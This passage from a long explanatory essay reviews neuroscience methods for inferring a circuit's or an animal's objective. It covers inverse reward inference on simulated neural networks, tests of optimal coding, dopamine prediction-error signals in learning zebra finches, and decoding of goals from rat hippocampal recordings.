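Value is defined slightly differently here, as the total future reward, minus coding costs, above the circuit's long-run average, with no discounting. Researchers therefore don't have to guess a discount factor, but they must assume that the circuit doesn't discount.

### Running the rule backwards

For a circuit with no external input, Chalk and colleagues derive the reward directly from the firing. If every neuron follows the optimal rule, then in the long run the value of a pattern depends on how much more often it occurs than it would if the neurons were independent:

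V(σ) = nλ log [p(σ) / Π_i p(σ_i)]

The immediate reward is this value plus the coding cost, minus the expected value of the next pattern. After substitution, nearly everything cancels:

r(σ) = Σ_i log [p(σ_i | σ_/i) / p(σ_i)], up to scale and an added constant

For each neuron, the formula compares how likely its current state is given the other neurons with how likely that state is overall.

Suppose we record two neurons that each fire half the time and agree 80% of the time, without knowing what they are for. When they agree, each neuron's state has probability 0.8 given the other's state and 0.5 overall. The log of 0.8/0.5 is 0.47, so the sum over both neurons is 0.94. When they disagree, the log of 0.2/0.5 is −0.92, and the sum is −1.83. The inferred goal is agreement, and the difference between the two sums, 2.77, is the same gap that made 80% optimal in the table.

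The inferred reward depends on how often a pattern occurs relative to chance, not just on how common it is. In a different pair, both neurons might be silent 50% of the time, both fire 30% of the time, and only one fire the remaining 20%, with each neuron equally often the one that fires. Joint silence is the most common pattern, but the formula gives it a reward of 0.66 and gives joint firing 1.26. Each neuron fires only 40% of the time, so joint firing exceeds its chance rate by a larger ratio. If the neurons were independent, every ratio would be 1 and every reward 0, whatever their firing rates.

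The scale of the reward is arbitrary because λ is unknown. A circuit that gains a lot from agreement but has a high coding cost will fire exactly like one that gains little and has a low coding cost. Apart from this scale, Chalk and colleagues find that there is generally only one solution as long as the coding cost isn't zero. This is consistent with the earlier results on ambiguous rewards because the uniqueness comes from two assumptions. The reward can depend only on the current pattern, which excludes potential shaping, and the coding cost specifies exactly how rewards turn into firing, which excludes planners that choose badly on purpose.

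### Three simulated circuits

Chalk and colleagues tested the method on simulated networks whose reward they had set. The first had eight neurons and an input that switched between two values. The network got a reward of 1 for firing exactly two spikes when the input had one value and exactly six when it had the other. They optimised the neurons' responses for this reward, then tried to recover it from the firing. No closed formula exists for networks with an external input, so they searched numerically for the value function that made the observed firing most probable and calculated the reward from that.

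The search did not restrict the form of the reward, so each of the 512 combinations of pattern and input could have had its own value. The inferred rewards nevertheless fell into two groups, and the higher group contained exactly the patterns with the right number of spikes. With less data, the two groups blurred together. The inferred rewards are more informative than the individual neurons' responses. Chalk and colleagues point out that it is hard to guess from those responses what the network is doing.

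The second network had seven neurons that received input from seven pixels, each either on or off. It had to signal whether at least four pixels were on, while keeping the coding cost low. The reward for a pattern of spikes is the log of the probability that an ideal reader would give to the correct answer after seeing it. If five spikes made "four or more" 90% likely, the reward would be log 0.9 = −0.11 when at least four pixels were on and log 0.1 = −2.3 when fewer were.

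The neurons' responses changed smoothly with the number of pixels and showed no sharp threshold at four. The inferred reward did show this threshold, following one curve for images with three pixels or fewer and another for images with four or more. A researcher could then check whether the inferred reward was proportional to the log probability, as it should be if the network was encoding this feature as efficiently as its costs allowed.

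Neither network could have been much larger. A circuit of n neurons has 2ⁿ patterns, and the unrestricted method can estimate their probabilities only if they occur often enough in the recording. An hour of recording in 20-millisecond bins contains 180,000 bins, which is too few for every pattern of 18 neurons to occur even once.

For larger circuits, the method approximates value with a simpler function that has a bias for each neuron and a coupling for each pair. Chalk and colleagues used this approximation for a ring of 12 neurons, with a reward of 1 whenever four adjacent neurons were active and the rest were silent. After optimisation, nearby neurons excited each other and distant ones inhibited each other, so a hill of activity drifted around the ring. Similar ring models are influential explanations of how flies and rodents track which way they are facing.

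The approximation makes the reward function ambiguous again. Fitting a ring of 12 neurons gives 78 numbers (66 couplings and 12 biases), but the reward function has 4,096 values, so many reward functions fit. To choose among them, the researcher has to assume what kind of reward to expect.

### A wrong form that fits well

Chalk and colleagues compared three assumptions about the ring's reward. The "sparse" assumption is that only a few patterns have a reward above zero, which was true of this network. The "pairwise" assumption is that the reward is built from pairs of neurons, and the "global" assumption is that it depends only on how many neurons are active.

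The sparse, pairwise and global forms of the inferred reward all fit the true reward reasonably well, averaged over the patterns the network visited. When the coding cost was raised and the network optimised again, the sparse and pairwise forms predicted the change in its activity, but the global form did not.

The global form probably fitted well because the ring keeps its activity in a single hill, so it rarely produced the patterns that this form wrongly rewards. Four of the 12 neurons can be active in 495 ways, but the four are adjacent in only 12 of them, so a reward for "any four" is wrong for the other 483. The cheese and the light in one corner of the maze posed the same problem. Here, a higher coding cost separated the two goals.

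### Every circuit optimises something

The formula for the reward contains only probabilities, so it returns a reward function for anything with a stable pattern of activity. The pairwise approximation used for the ring is the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Two neighbouring atoms in a magnet that point the same way 80% of the time would also get 0.94 for agreement and −1.83 for disagreement. Every circuit is therefore optimal for some reward, and a good fit in one condition is no evidence that the circuit has a function.

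The order in which patterns follow each other can contradict the model even in one condition, though this doesn't help much. Suppose neuron 2 copies neuron 1 80% of the time, but neuron 1 ignores neuron 2 and fires at random. If they update equally often, they will agree 65% of the time. From this, the formula gives a mild reward for agreement, which implies that each neuron should follow the other 65% of the time. In the recording, neuron 1 would follow neuron 2 50% of the time and neuron 2 would follow neuron 1 80% of the time, and no shared reward could make that optimal. But passing this check only shows that a circuit's neurons influence each other equally, which is also true of the atoms.

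Chalk and colleagues therefore use predictions to support their approach. They hypothesize that when a circuit's circumstances change, its firing adapts but its function stays the same. After inferring a reward function for the eight-neuron network, they made one input value rarer or removed a cell, and used the inferred reward to predict how the remaining neurons should respond. The predictions improved when the reward was inferred from more data. For the pixel network, the theory predicts that if pixels are on less often, the neurons will split into two types with different average firing rates. In the ring, removing connections between distant neurons should produce two uncoordinated hills, and forcing certain neurons to stay active should hold the hill in place.

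A prediction is a better test when the neurons have to change their rules of response to keep achieving the goal. If the eight-neuron network loses a cell, for example, the other seven must each fire 86% of the time instead of 75% to keep producing six spikes, whereas atoms in a damaged magnet go on interacting as before. Doubling λ for the two neurons that agree 80% of the time is a weaker test. The theory predicts that they will then agree 67% of the time, but heating the two atoms to twice their absolute temperature would have the same effect.

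Even then, some of that increase could happen without adaptation, because each neuron already responds to how many others are firing. The right comparison is therefore with a damaged circuit that keeps its old rules. Chalk and colleagues used an easier comparison, with the distribution of activity before the change. Their simulations also couldn't show whether circuits adapt, because the team produced each "adapted" network by optimising it again for the true reward. They adjusted λ by hand each time to keep the average coding cost constant, and an experimenter would have to make a similar assumption about a real circuit.

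Real neurons do adapt in some cases. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* (Koren and Panzeri, 2026) describes an experiment on H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in flies. The neuron's response curve became shallower and covered a wider range when the stimulus varied more, and became steeper when it varied less. Chalk and colleagues accept that real circuits may adapt only partly, and suggest checking whether the changes at least move the circuit towards a higher score on the inferred objective.

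### When the constraints are wrong

The method attributes anything the coding cost can't explain to reward. Real neurons have other costs, and Chalk and colleagues acknowledge that these will end up in the inferred reward. In the pair that fired together 30% of the time, joint firing had an inferred reward of 1.26. If each spike also carried an energy penalty of 0.5, the benefit of firing together would have to be 2.26, because the two spikes would subtract 1. The method would still predict correctly as long as the energy penalty stayed the same, but it would understate what the circuit gains from firing.

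Koren and Panzeri review evidence that energy costs shape neural activity. In one comparison, they optimised simulated spiking networks either to track a signal accurately or to do so while saving energy. Both kinds of network tracked the signal about equally well. The variance of the spike counts was about equal to their mean in the energy-saving networks, as it is in sensory cortex, but about half the mean in the others.

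Koren and Panzeri also discuss a drawback relevant to the two neurons that tend to agree. When neurons fire together more than the stimulus accounts for, their spikes often carry less information about it. Yet in recordings from mouse cortex, these correlations were stronger on trials where the mouse chose correctly. Koren and Panzeri suggest that correlated spikes are easier to pass on, because the receiving neuron responds best to inputs that arrive close together. An inferred reward for agreement might therefore reflect how the next circuit responds to its inputs rather than what this one computes.

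The model also assumes that the next pattern depends only on the current one, although a real neuron that has just fired needs time to recover. Chalk and colleagues could include several time steps in each state, but that would multiply the number of states. They assume that all neurons maximise the same reward, that each one is optimised with full knowledge of how the others behave, and that the circuit is exactly optimal. If it is only roughly optimal, the method will treat its imperfections as part of the goal.

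### Testing an objective known in advance

Tkačik also worked on a method that makes nearly the opposite trade. In *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems* (Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues, 2021), the researcher has to propose the objective, but the circuit only has to satisfy it approximately. The method describes a neuron by a set of parameters θ, such as the shape of its response curve, and scores them with a utility function U(θ). Before looking at the data, it gives each set of parameters a probability that rises with its utility:

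P(θ) ∝ exp[βU(θ)]

With β = 0, all parameters are equally likely and the system isn't optimised at all. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best parameters. The researcher finds the β that makes the recordings most probable, then tests whether it explains them significantly better than β = 0. To make β easier to interpret, Młynarski and colleagues convert it to a scale on which 0 is the average utility of random parameters and 1 is the highest possible utility. If random parameters had an average utility of 2 and the best had a utility of 10, a system with a utility of 7.5 would be at (7.5 − 2)/(10 − 2) ≈ 0.69 on this scale.

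Młynarski and colleagues found that average score for 250 neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaques. The proposed objective was sparse coding, which predicts that a neuron should respond strongly to a few natural images and hardly at all to the rest. Of the 250 neurons, 204 did better than 95% of random filters. Scores varied widely, with one group of 135 neurons scoring 0.94, another of 95 scoring 0.52, and the remaining 20 scoring about 0. Random filters are easy to beat, since a neuron could do so just by responding to one compact patch of the image, which it might do because of how it is wired. The researchers present the analysis as a demonstration of their method, not as a conclusion about the visual cortex.

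Their analysis of 117 cells from the rat retina is more persuasive because it compared two objectives and rejected one, which shows that the method doesn't find support for every objective. The cells scored 0.85 for predictive coding, which means signalling how the light differs from what its recent past would predict. The alternative objective was to send as much information as possible about the light at each instant. The best β for this objective was negative, meaning the cells were less likely to give the responses that would have served it.

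Młynarski and colleagues warn that a more flexible utility function makes it easier to claim that a system is optimal. If the utility function is completely free, the researcher has to assume that the system is optimal and can only infer what it is optimal for. Młynarski and colleagues characterise the method of Chalk and colleagues in this way. Inferring an unknown objective when the system is only approximately optimal remains future work, and Chalk and colleagues expect that it would require restricting the possible rewards.

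An objective proposed in advance may be wrong. In 1981, Simon Laughlin found that the response curve of a visual neuron in the blowfly closely matched the curve that would transmit the most information about natural contrasts, and the cell became a classic example of a neuron with a known objective. Park and Pillow (2026), in *Bayesian efficient coding*, reanalysed his data and found that a different objective fits better. Assuming that the neuron minimises the average square root of the error in estimating contrast, instead of maximising information, reduces the typical gap between the predicted and measured curves from 0.051 to 0.015. A neuron that maximised information would use every response level equally often, but the real cell uses the middle levels more.

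*Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* (2023) studies the same type of cell, assuming that blowflies use contrast to choose the most nutritious flowers and fruit. According to Park and Pillow, the code that maximizes reward in these choices matches the one they identified. They take this as independent support, and it makes their result less likely to be a quirk of ten data points. But because both objectives predict the same response curve, we can't tell from the curve whether the cell is "for" estimating contrast or for finding food.

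The inferred objective also depends on the environment the researcher assumes the neuron is adapted to. Park and Pillow analysed a recording from H1 with a family of objectives in which a larger exponent p penalises large errors more heavily. The best match was p = 5.75 if they assumed the fly's world resembled the laboratory stimulus, and p = 8.5 if they assumed extreme motion was more common. These assumptions play the same role as a monkey's beliefs about food boxes, because a neuron that handles extreme motion well may be adapted to a world with a lot of it or to one where mistakes about it do more harm. Park and Pillow say the exponents describe this recording and are not predictive estimates of the neuron's real objective.

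### Recordings from living neurons

Chalk and colleagues reported only simulations, and as of December 2026 no one appears to have published results from applying their method to real recordings. A plausible reason is that it needs a lot of data. A first test could infer the reward for a small group of retinal cells under one set of stimuli, then predict how the cells would respond after adapting to another.

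The closest experiment so far used a different method, on rat neurons growing in a dish. *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, 2023) tested a theory that describes the brain as minimising "free energy", a measure related to how improbable its sensory inputs are under its model of the world. Critics have said that this theory can be made to fit any data, an objection much like the one about magnets, and Isomura and colleagues responded by making predictions.

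Isomura and colleagues stimulated each culture of neurons through 32 electrodes, using two hidden signals that switched on and off at random. Half of the electrodes followed the first signal 75% of the time and the second 25%, and the other half did the reverse. Over 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to the first signal and others to the second. The researchers fitted a simple network model to the first ten sessions, worked out the cost function that the model's activity would minimise, and used it to predict how the connections would change. By session 100, the error in the predicted connection strengths was below 4%, and they report predicting more than 80% of the neurons' responses.

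This is a forecast from a cost function inferred from living cells, which goes further than a fit in one condition. But Isomura and colleagues estimated the connections by fitting the same network model to the later responses, rather than measuring them directly, so the 4% partly reflects the use of one model for both the forecast and the estimate. The 80% is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how much the responses changed after session 10. If they changed little, a forecast of no change would also do well.

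They also used drugs to make some cultures more excitable and others less. Both changes made the neurons specialise less well. The simulated network also specialised poorly when its prior probability that a signal would be on was set to 80% or 20% instead of the correct 50%. This matches the theory, but many models of learning would also predict that neurons specialise poorly when they fire in response to almost everything or almost nothing.

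## Reading the objective from dopamine signals

The methods so far infer an objective from behaviour or from patterns of firing. If some part of the brain already scores what the animal does, researchers could record that score instead. Dopamine is the obvious candidate because, on the standard account, it carries the prediction error described earlier, rising when an outcome is better than the animal expected and falling when it is worse. An experimenter could list the events that raise or lower an animal's dopamine and infer its goals from them.

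Most of the evidence for this account comes from animals working for food or juice, where the experimenter already knows the goal. Songbirds are a harder test. A young male zebra finch memorises his father's song, then practises for weeks until he can sing something close to it, without being fed for singing well. Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) describes an experiment in which each bird was alone in a soundproof room and sang whenever he liked, so any reward for singing well had to come from his own brain.

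### Better than the last eleven

Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, recorded from six young male finches. They isolated each bird at about 47 days old, by which age a finch has usually memorised its father's song. They put a fluorescent dopamine sensor and an optical fibre into Area X, the part of the basal ganglia that specialises in song. The basal ganglia are deep brain structures that help animals learn actions. The recordings ran from day 61 to day 100, and a finch's song usually stops changing at about day 90.

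The song consists of a few distinct sounds, called syllables, and the six birds had 25 between them. Kasdin and colleagues described each rendition of a syllable by 124 acoustic measurements, which they compressed to 23. Their target for each syllable was the median version the bird sang after day 90. They defined the *relative quality* of a rendition as how close it came to this target compared with the average of the previous 11 renditions.

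Suppose a bird's last 11 renditions were on average 10 units from the target, and the next is 8 units away, which is 2 units better than usual. Three weeks later, the bird's average distance might be 5 units, so the same sound would be 3 units worse than usual. If dopamine carries a prediction error, it should rise in the first case and fall in the second.

The researchers compared each day's best 10% of renditions with its worst 10%. Dopamine rose significantly after the best renditions in 24 of the 25 syllables and fell significantly after the worst in all 25. The response came about a quarter of a second after the syllable began, and it increased steadily from the worst 10% of renditions to the best 10%. Renditions that matched the recent average produced no significant change.

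This definition already builds in a comparison with the recent past, so Kasdin and colleagues also tested whether the past matters. They used an *actor–critic* model, in which one component (the actor) produces the song and another (the critic) predicts how good it will be. After each rendition the prediction V moves a fraction of the way towards the result R:

δ = R − V, then V ← V + ηδ

With η = 0.2, the previous rendition contributes 0.2 times its quality to the prediction, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that 0.128. A good recent rendition should therefore lower the dopamine response to the current one. If dopamine only measured the mismatch with a fixed target, earlier renditions would make no difference. In the recordings, better earlier renditions lowered the response to the current one, and including them improved the fit for 22 of the 25 syllables.

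The actor–critic model may need changing. In *Learning the sound inventory of a complex vocal skill via an intrinsic reward*, Toutounji, Zai and colleagues (2024) found that the standard version can't explain how efficiently young finches learn several syllables. They replaced its single actor with several independent ones that maximise a shared reward. Kasdin and colleagues' test doesn't depend on the number of actors, because many reinforcement-learning models contain the same prediction error.

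All these effects are small. The model with 11 past renditions explained about 1% of the variation in dopamine from one rendition to the next, and the pattern is clear only because the researchers had more than 100,000 renditions with dopamine data. Recordings like these can reveal what a bird is working towards over several weeks, though a single dopamine reading says almost nothing about a single syllable.

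### The dopamine vector

Relative quality requires a target, which an experimenter studying an unfamiliar animal wouldn't have. Kasdin and colleagues' second analysis does without one:

1. Take 150 consecutive renditions of a syllable, with the acoustic features of each and the dopamine level that followed it.
2. Find the weighted mix of features that correlates best with dopamine. This mix defines a direction in acoustic space, the *dopamine vector*.
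3. Take a later block of 150 renditions from the same day, and measure how far the median rendition has moved along that direction.
4. Repeat this throughout development, starting a new block every 25 renditions, and compare the average movement with what comes out when the dopamine readings are shuffled.

If a syllable has only two features, pitch and length, and dopamine tends to be higher after high, short renditions, the vector might be 0.8 for pitch and −0.6 for length. If the bird's typical pitch later rises by 0.5 and its typical length falls by 0.2, the song has moved 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 in the direction of higher dopamine. If pitch rises by 0.3 and length by 0.4, the two contributions cancel, so the song has changed without moving in that direction.

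Averaged over the 25 syllables, the song moved towards higher dopamine by significantly more than in the shuffled data. Blocks of only ten renditions were enough to detect the effect. The movement was 15% of the average movement along a straight line to the adult song. Some of that shortfall is probably due to noise, since 150 weak readings can't determine a direction in 23 dimensions very precisely.

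Dopamine might merely have followed a change already under way in the song. To check this, the researchers looked at moments when the song changed course sharply. Dopamine at those moments correlated with the direction the song was about to take, not the direction it had come from. A teaching signal should show this pattern, but something else could still drive both dopamine and the change in song. Kasdin and colleagues say that proof would require switching dopamine on or off for particular syllables while the bird is still learning.

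The vector gives only a direction, so to find a bird's goal, an experimenter would have to keep recording until dopamine no longer favoured any change.

Kasdin and colleagues have since published an *Author Correction*, which says that an error in converting the sound files had cut off the loudest peaks in 15.9% of the audio data. They redid every analysis with the original sound and report that the results and conclusions hold. They also amended text in the results section, so figures may differ slightly between versions.

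### A second laboratory

A group at Duke University independently reached a similar result. Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, found that dopamine in the same region tracked the quality of young finches' singing from one rendition to the next. They used a different measure of quality, in which a neural network estimated the bird's age from the sound of a syllable and older-sounding renditions counted as better (Qi, 2024, *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning*). Dopamine was higher after the most mature-sounding 10% of renditions than after the least mature-sounding 10%. A quirk in one group's acoustic measurements or a fault in its sound files would be unlikely to produce the same pattern in the other's data.

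Qi also tested whether the birds need the signal by blocking one type of dopamine receptor in Area X, which slowed their learning without reducing how much they sang. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* (Saravanan, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2019) studied how another species, the Bengalese finch, adjusts when headphones shift the pitch of the birds' own voices. Depleting dopamine disrupted that adjustment, but it also changed how the birds sounded, which makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to learning.

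Kasdin and colleagues cite more specific evidence from stimulation experiments in adult birds. Experimenters activated the dopamine fibres in Area X whenever a bird sang a chosen syllable at a high pitch, and the bird began to sing that syllable higher. This shows that dopamine can change a song. But the experimenters had in effect replaced the bird's reward function for that syllable, so it would be odd to say that the bird had wanted a higher pitch all along.

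Dopamine in a songbird's Area X resembles the training reward of an artificial agent because it shapes later renditions of a syllable but peaks too long after the syllable begins to do much to improve the current one. In an untreated bird, the signal is evidence of a goal only because another circuit compares the song with a standard and passes on the result.

### When a female arrives

A male finch's priorities change during courtship. Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, studied adult males that could pursue water, a well-sung song and a mate. They measured dopamine in Area X and in the medial striatum, a neighbouring region outside the song circuit.

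Thirsty birds learned that pecking within eight seconds of a coloured light gave them a 70% chance of getting water from a spout. When alone and silent, they responded to the light 78% of the time. They responded less when singing alone and least when singing to a female, and their dopamine response to the light also shrank.

It isn't certain that the smaller response reflects less interest in water, since singing may simply dampen responses to lights. The dopamine response to a light of another colour also fell sharply during singing, though that light never led to water and the birds had always ignored it. In Area X, singing accounted for most of the fall in the response to the water light, and the female's presence made no significant further difference. In the medial striatum, both singing and the female's presence mattered.

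A computer played a 50-millisecond burst of song-like noise over one syllable in half of its renditions, so the bird heard a mistake it hadn't made. The noise changed the outcome but not the movement, so a signal that only reflected movement wouldn't respond to it. In Area X, dopamine fell after the noise and rose when the bird sang the syllable without it. Roeser and colleagues expressed the difference as an error score in standard deviations and counted anything above 2 as significant.

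| Event | Area X | Medial striatum |
|---|---|---|
| Song error, male alone (error score) | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| Song error, male singing to a female (error score) | 3.4 | No response |
| Female calls while the male is silent (mean response) | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Female calls during the male's song (mean response) | 4.5 | 1.9 |

During courtship, song errors changed dopamine in Area X about half as much as before, and the female's calls began to affect it. Playing knocking sounds, bursts of noise or recordings of female calls during the male's song had no reliable effect, so an unexpected sound wasn't enough to change dopamine. Roeser and colleagues conclude that dopamine retunes to whichever objective currently has priority.

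That conclusion fits the data well, though the change was partial. The courting males still had a significant error score. The rises after clean syllables shrank by 64% on average, but the dips after noise shrank by only 27%, with enormous variation between recordings. It is also unclear what the male was responding to when the female called. Unlike a recording, a live female chooses when to call, perhaps just after a good phrase or while turning towards him. Her call may matter as one of several signs that she is interested.

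Dopamine signals in the two regions differed so much that the inferred goal depends on the recording site. An experimenter who recorded only from the medial striatum would have concluded that finches care about water and hardly at all about their song. The change during courtship also makes it harder to find a single reward function, because one function could describe both situations only if the state included the female's presence.

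### Is the adult song the goal?

Kasdin and colleagues measured quality against the song each bird eventually sang, but a young finch is supposed to be copying its father. This matters because any sound that dopamine reinforces will tend to end up in the adult song. If dopamine in some bird happened to reward a squeak that its father never made, the bird would learn to squeak, the squeak would become part of the target, and dopamine would appear to track progress towards the goal. The age score has the same weakness, since it treats whatever birds sing later as better.

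The noise experiments help because they show that dopamine depends on how the song sounds, not just on the direction in which it is developing. Kasdin and colleagues also made one comparison involving the father's song, using three syllables in which the young bird was starting to add an element of its father's version. On a single day, about half of the renditions contained that element (for one syllable, 423 with it and 402 without). In all three syllables, dopamine was higher when the element was present.

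But the researchers chose elements that these birds went on to keep, so the father's song and the adult song match on those elements. A better test would look at elements of the father's song that a bird sang occasionally but never adopted. If dopamine rose for those too, the father's song would be the better description of the goal. If it didn't, the bird might have misremembered the song, or might never have been trying to copy all of it.

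Even a perfect version of this experiment would leave some ambiguity, because prediction errors are the same under any potential-based shaping of the reward, as shown earlier. The recordings can show that a bird's brain treats one rendition as better than expected, but not whether closeness to the father's song is rewarding in itself or only a step towards something else, such as attracting a mate.

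### Singing raises dopamine, and so does starting

Dopamine was also elevated whenever the birds sang, however well or badly, according to Nautilus' *What Birdsong Says About Motivation*, which covers the Duke experiment. An experimenter who ranked a finch's activities by dopamine level would conclude that the bird prefers singing badly to being silent.

That conclusion may be plausible. *Intrinsic motivation for singing in songbirds is enhanced by temporary singing suppression and regulated by dopamine* treats singing as an internal reward. It distinguishes "wanting" to do something, which in mammals involves dopamine, from "liking" the result, which involves opioids. The general rise could reflect how much the bird wants to sing.

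Qi and colleagues found a more mechanical cause. The brain areas that control the song also send signals to Area X, where they trigger the release of acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, which raises dopamine. The birds needed acetylcholine to learn, but only dopamine tracked how well they had learned to sing. Roeser and colleagues' results are consistent with this. During singing, the baseline level of dopamine in Area X rose, but the firing of the dopamine neurons that supply it did not. A fibre that measures dopamine release therefore picks up more than the prediction errors those neurons may carry.

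Kasdin and colleagues corrected for the general rise by subtracting each syllable's average response for the day. The subtraction is reasonable when comparing good and bad renditions of one syllable, because both include the rise. But it also hides any response that occurs every time the bird sings the syllable.

Xiao and Roberts (2026) found such a response in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*. An adult finch sings its syllables in a fixed sequence, called a motif, which lasts about a second. Dopamine in Area X peaked as each motif began, before the bird had sung anything it could evaluate. Someone who read every rise in dopamine as a sign of achievement would wrongly conclude that the finch's goal is to start singing.

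The dopamine signal can also be read as a prediction error. Like the cheese in the maze, the end of a motif should surprise a beginner but not an adult, which almost always finishes a motif it has started. The adult's expectation changes at the start of the motif instead. If completing a motif is worth 1 and the adult's expectation rises from 0.2 to 1 when it starts singing one, the prediction error at that moment is 0.8, ignoring discounting over so short a time. The dopamine peak should therefore move from the end of the motif to the beginning as the bird learns.

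Xiao and Roberts looked for this shift in public data from Qi and colleagues, covering 7,029 motifs from five young birds. The peak did move from late in the motif towards the start. The match with theory isn't perfect, because finches usually sing a few introductory notes that also predict the motif, and in the simplest version of the theory the peak should move back to those notes. Xiao and Roberts don't claim that dopamine follows the textbook algorithm.

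To test what the signal does, they also used light to suppress dopamine release in Area X of 17 adults for 100 milliseconds at a fixed point in the song, over about nine days. Song deteriorated in seven of the ten birds whose pulses fell near the beginning or end of the motif, but in only one of the seven whose pulses fell in the middle. With so few birds, the evidence is thin. The reported p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.05. The damage was striking, though. It often grew worse after the pulses stopped, and four birds gradually lost whole syllables. Boosting dopamine at the same point in five other birds caused no such decline. Xiao and Roberts conclude that adults need this signal to keep the song they have learned.

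### Movement or causes instead of prediction errors

Some neuroscientists link dopamine to *vigour*, meaning how fast or forcefully an animal moves. A bird might sing its best renditions with more energy, and dopamine might track that energy.

Kasdin and colleagues tested this by evening out the loudness of the syllables before measuring their acoustic features. The dopamine responses to good and bad renditions stayed the same, so their measure of quality wasn't just tracking loudness. Qi found that dopamine was higher for louder and longer syllables, but concluded that dopamine doesn't drive vigour. Briefly's *Author Correction* reproduces a notice that the published version of this analysis had paired some loudness and duration values with the wrong dopamine readings. According to the notice, the journal has replaced the graphs. Comparing good and bad renditions of equal loudness and length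 would be a cleaner test.

Xiao and Roberts give a different argument against the vigour explanation. The birds whose songs deteriorated sang as often as before, in bouts of the same length, although they took longer to get from the introductory notes to the motif. If suppressing dopamine had made them less vigorous, we would expect them to sing less.

Dopamine could serve learning at some moments and movement at others. Devitt's *Acetylcholine Decides Dopamine's Role* describes research at New York University in which acetylcholine separates the dopamine signals for learning from those for movement. If that also holds in finches, an experimenter would need to record both chemicals to know which dopamine signals are evidence of a goal.

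Vijay Mohan Namboodiri and colleagues proposed a more radical alternative in 2022, in which dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning rather than signalling a prediction error. They suggested that animals learn mainly by looking backwards. When something important happens, the animal works out what usually comes before it. In one of their experiments, mice received sugar water at random times, and their dopamine response to it grew with experience. Under the usual prediction-error account, the response shouldn't grow.

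Lechen Qian and colleagues replied with an experiment in 2025. They taught mice that a smell predicted water, then gave extra water between trials. The dopamine response to the smell fell when the extra water came without warning, but stayed the same when a different smell signaled the extra water. A prediction-error model predicted this difference once it included the periods between trials, while the backward-looking model did not. The dispute will probably continue, because each side can adjust its assumptions about how the animal understands its situation.

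The birdsong results don't settle the question either, because Kasdin and colleagues compared prediction error only with a simple mismatch signal. This uncertainty is only a limited problem for inferring a goal, since on both accounts a good rendition is an event that matters to the bird. The accounts differ more over the peak at the start of a motif, which would mark either a jump in expected reward or an event whose causes are worth learning.

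### Where the standard comes from

An engineer gives an artificial agent its reward function, but a finch has to build its own from a song it heard as a chick. Kasdin and colleagues say that nobody knows how the brain stores this standard or compares the bird's singing with it. *Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one circuit does both.

The simulated circuit receives two inputs: sound, and signals from a song-control area that mark each moment in the song. As the circuit repeatedly hears the father's song, it adjusts its connections to cancel the sound it expects at each moment. Suppose the father's note has a strength of 5 at low frequencies and 2 at high ones. After learning, the circuit subtracts 5 and 2 at that point in the song. If the young bird later sings 5 and 2, nothing remains and the output neurons stay nearly silent. If it sings 7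 and 2, a difference of 2 remains at low frequencies and some of the neurons fire. Although the circuit has only learned to predict a sound, its activity now measures the young bird's error, so low activity can serve as a reward.

Gong and colleagues compared four versions of this circuit with recordings from adult finches. They played noise over some syllables and also recorded after deafening the birds. The version that learned through inhibitory neurons matched the recordings best. But the adults had finished learning long before, so the recordings test the finished circuit, not how it is supposed to develop.

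A simple artificial agent trained on the error signal learned by trial and error to reproduce the sound pattern of a real finch's song. In this model, the reward function is a by-product of learning to predict.

Gong and colleagues also used a simulation to run an experiment that would be very hard to do in a bird. They found the patterns of connections that stored the memory of the father's song and removed the correlation between those patterns and the song. The circuit still responded to errors, but the sound that produced the least activity shifted from the father's song towards silence, so the edit had changed the goal. If real finches work in the same way, disrupting the stored memory in a young bird should change which renditions raise its dopamine, and its song should then drift towards the new standard.

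## Decoding the current target and the value of options from brain activity

In most laboratory tasks the experimenter sets the animal's target by choosing where to put water, or sets the value of each option in drops of juice, whereas a finch practising alone sets its own standard. Researchers can therefore use a more direct method and train a decoder with the current target or value as the label for each moment of the recording. This method requires no theory of how the animal plans, but its weakness is that the decoder will use any of the many things in the recording that change along with the label.

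### One track, two sets of wells

Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, kept nearly everything constant except the label being decoded. Their rats ran back and forth in near darkness along a 2-metre track with ten identical water wells. On each lap a rat had to stop at both ends and, in each direction, at one well in the middle, where it licked for about a second before the water came. The middle well stayed the same for a block of 4 to 15 laps. Each session had three blocks, with the same middle well in blocks 1 and 3 and a different one in block 2. The surroundings at any given spot on the track stayed the same when the middle well changed.

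The team recorded 1,861 neurons in nine rats from CA1, a part of the hippocampus where many cells fire only when the animal is in a particular place. The cells' map of the track stayed the same when the wells changed. A position decoder trained on all the blocks together had an average error of 12.6 cm, compared with 12.7 cm for decoders trained separately on each block. But about 40% of the cells that kept firing in the same place had a significantly higher or lower firing rate in block 2.

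Golipour and colleagues used demixed principal component analysis to separate information about position from information about the goal. The method averages each neuron's activity for every combination of position and goal, then splits those averages into a part that changes with position and a part that changes with the goal. Suppose a cell fires at 10 spikes per second at one position and 2 at another under goal A, and at 12 and 4 under goal B. Position shifts its rate 4 above or below the average of 7, and the goal shifts it 1 above or below. Variance depends on the squares of these shifts, 16 and 1, so position accounts for 16/17 of the variance and the goal for 1/17, or about 6%.

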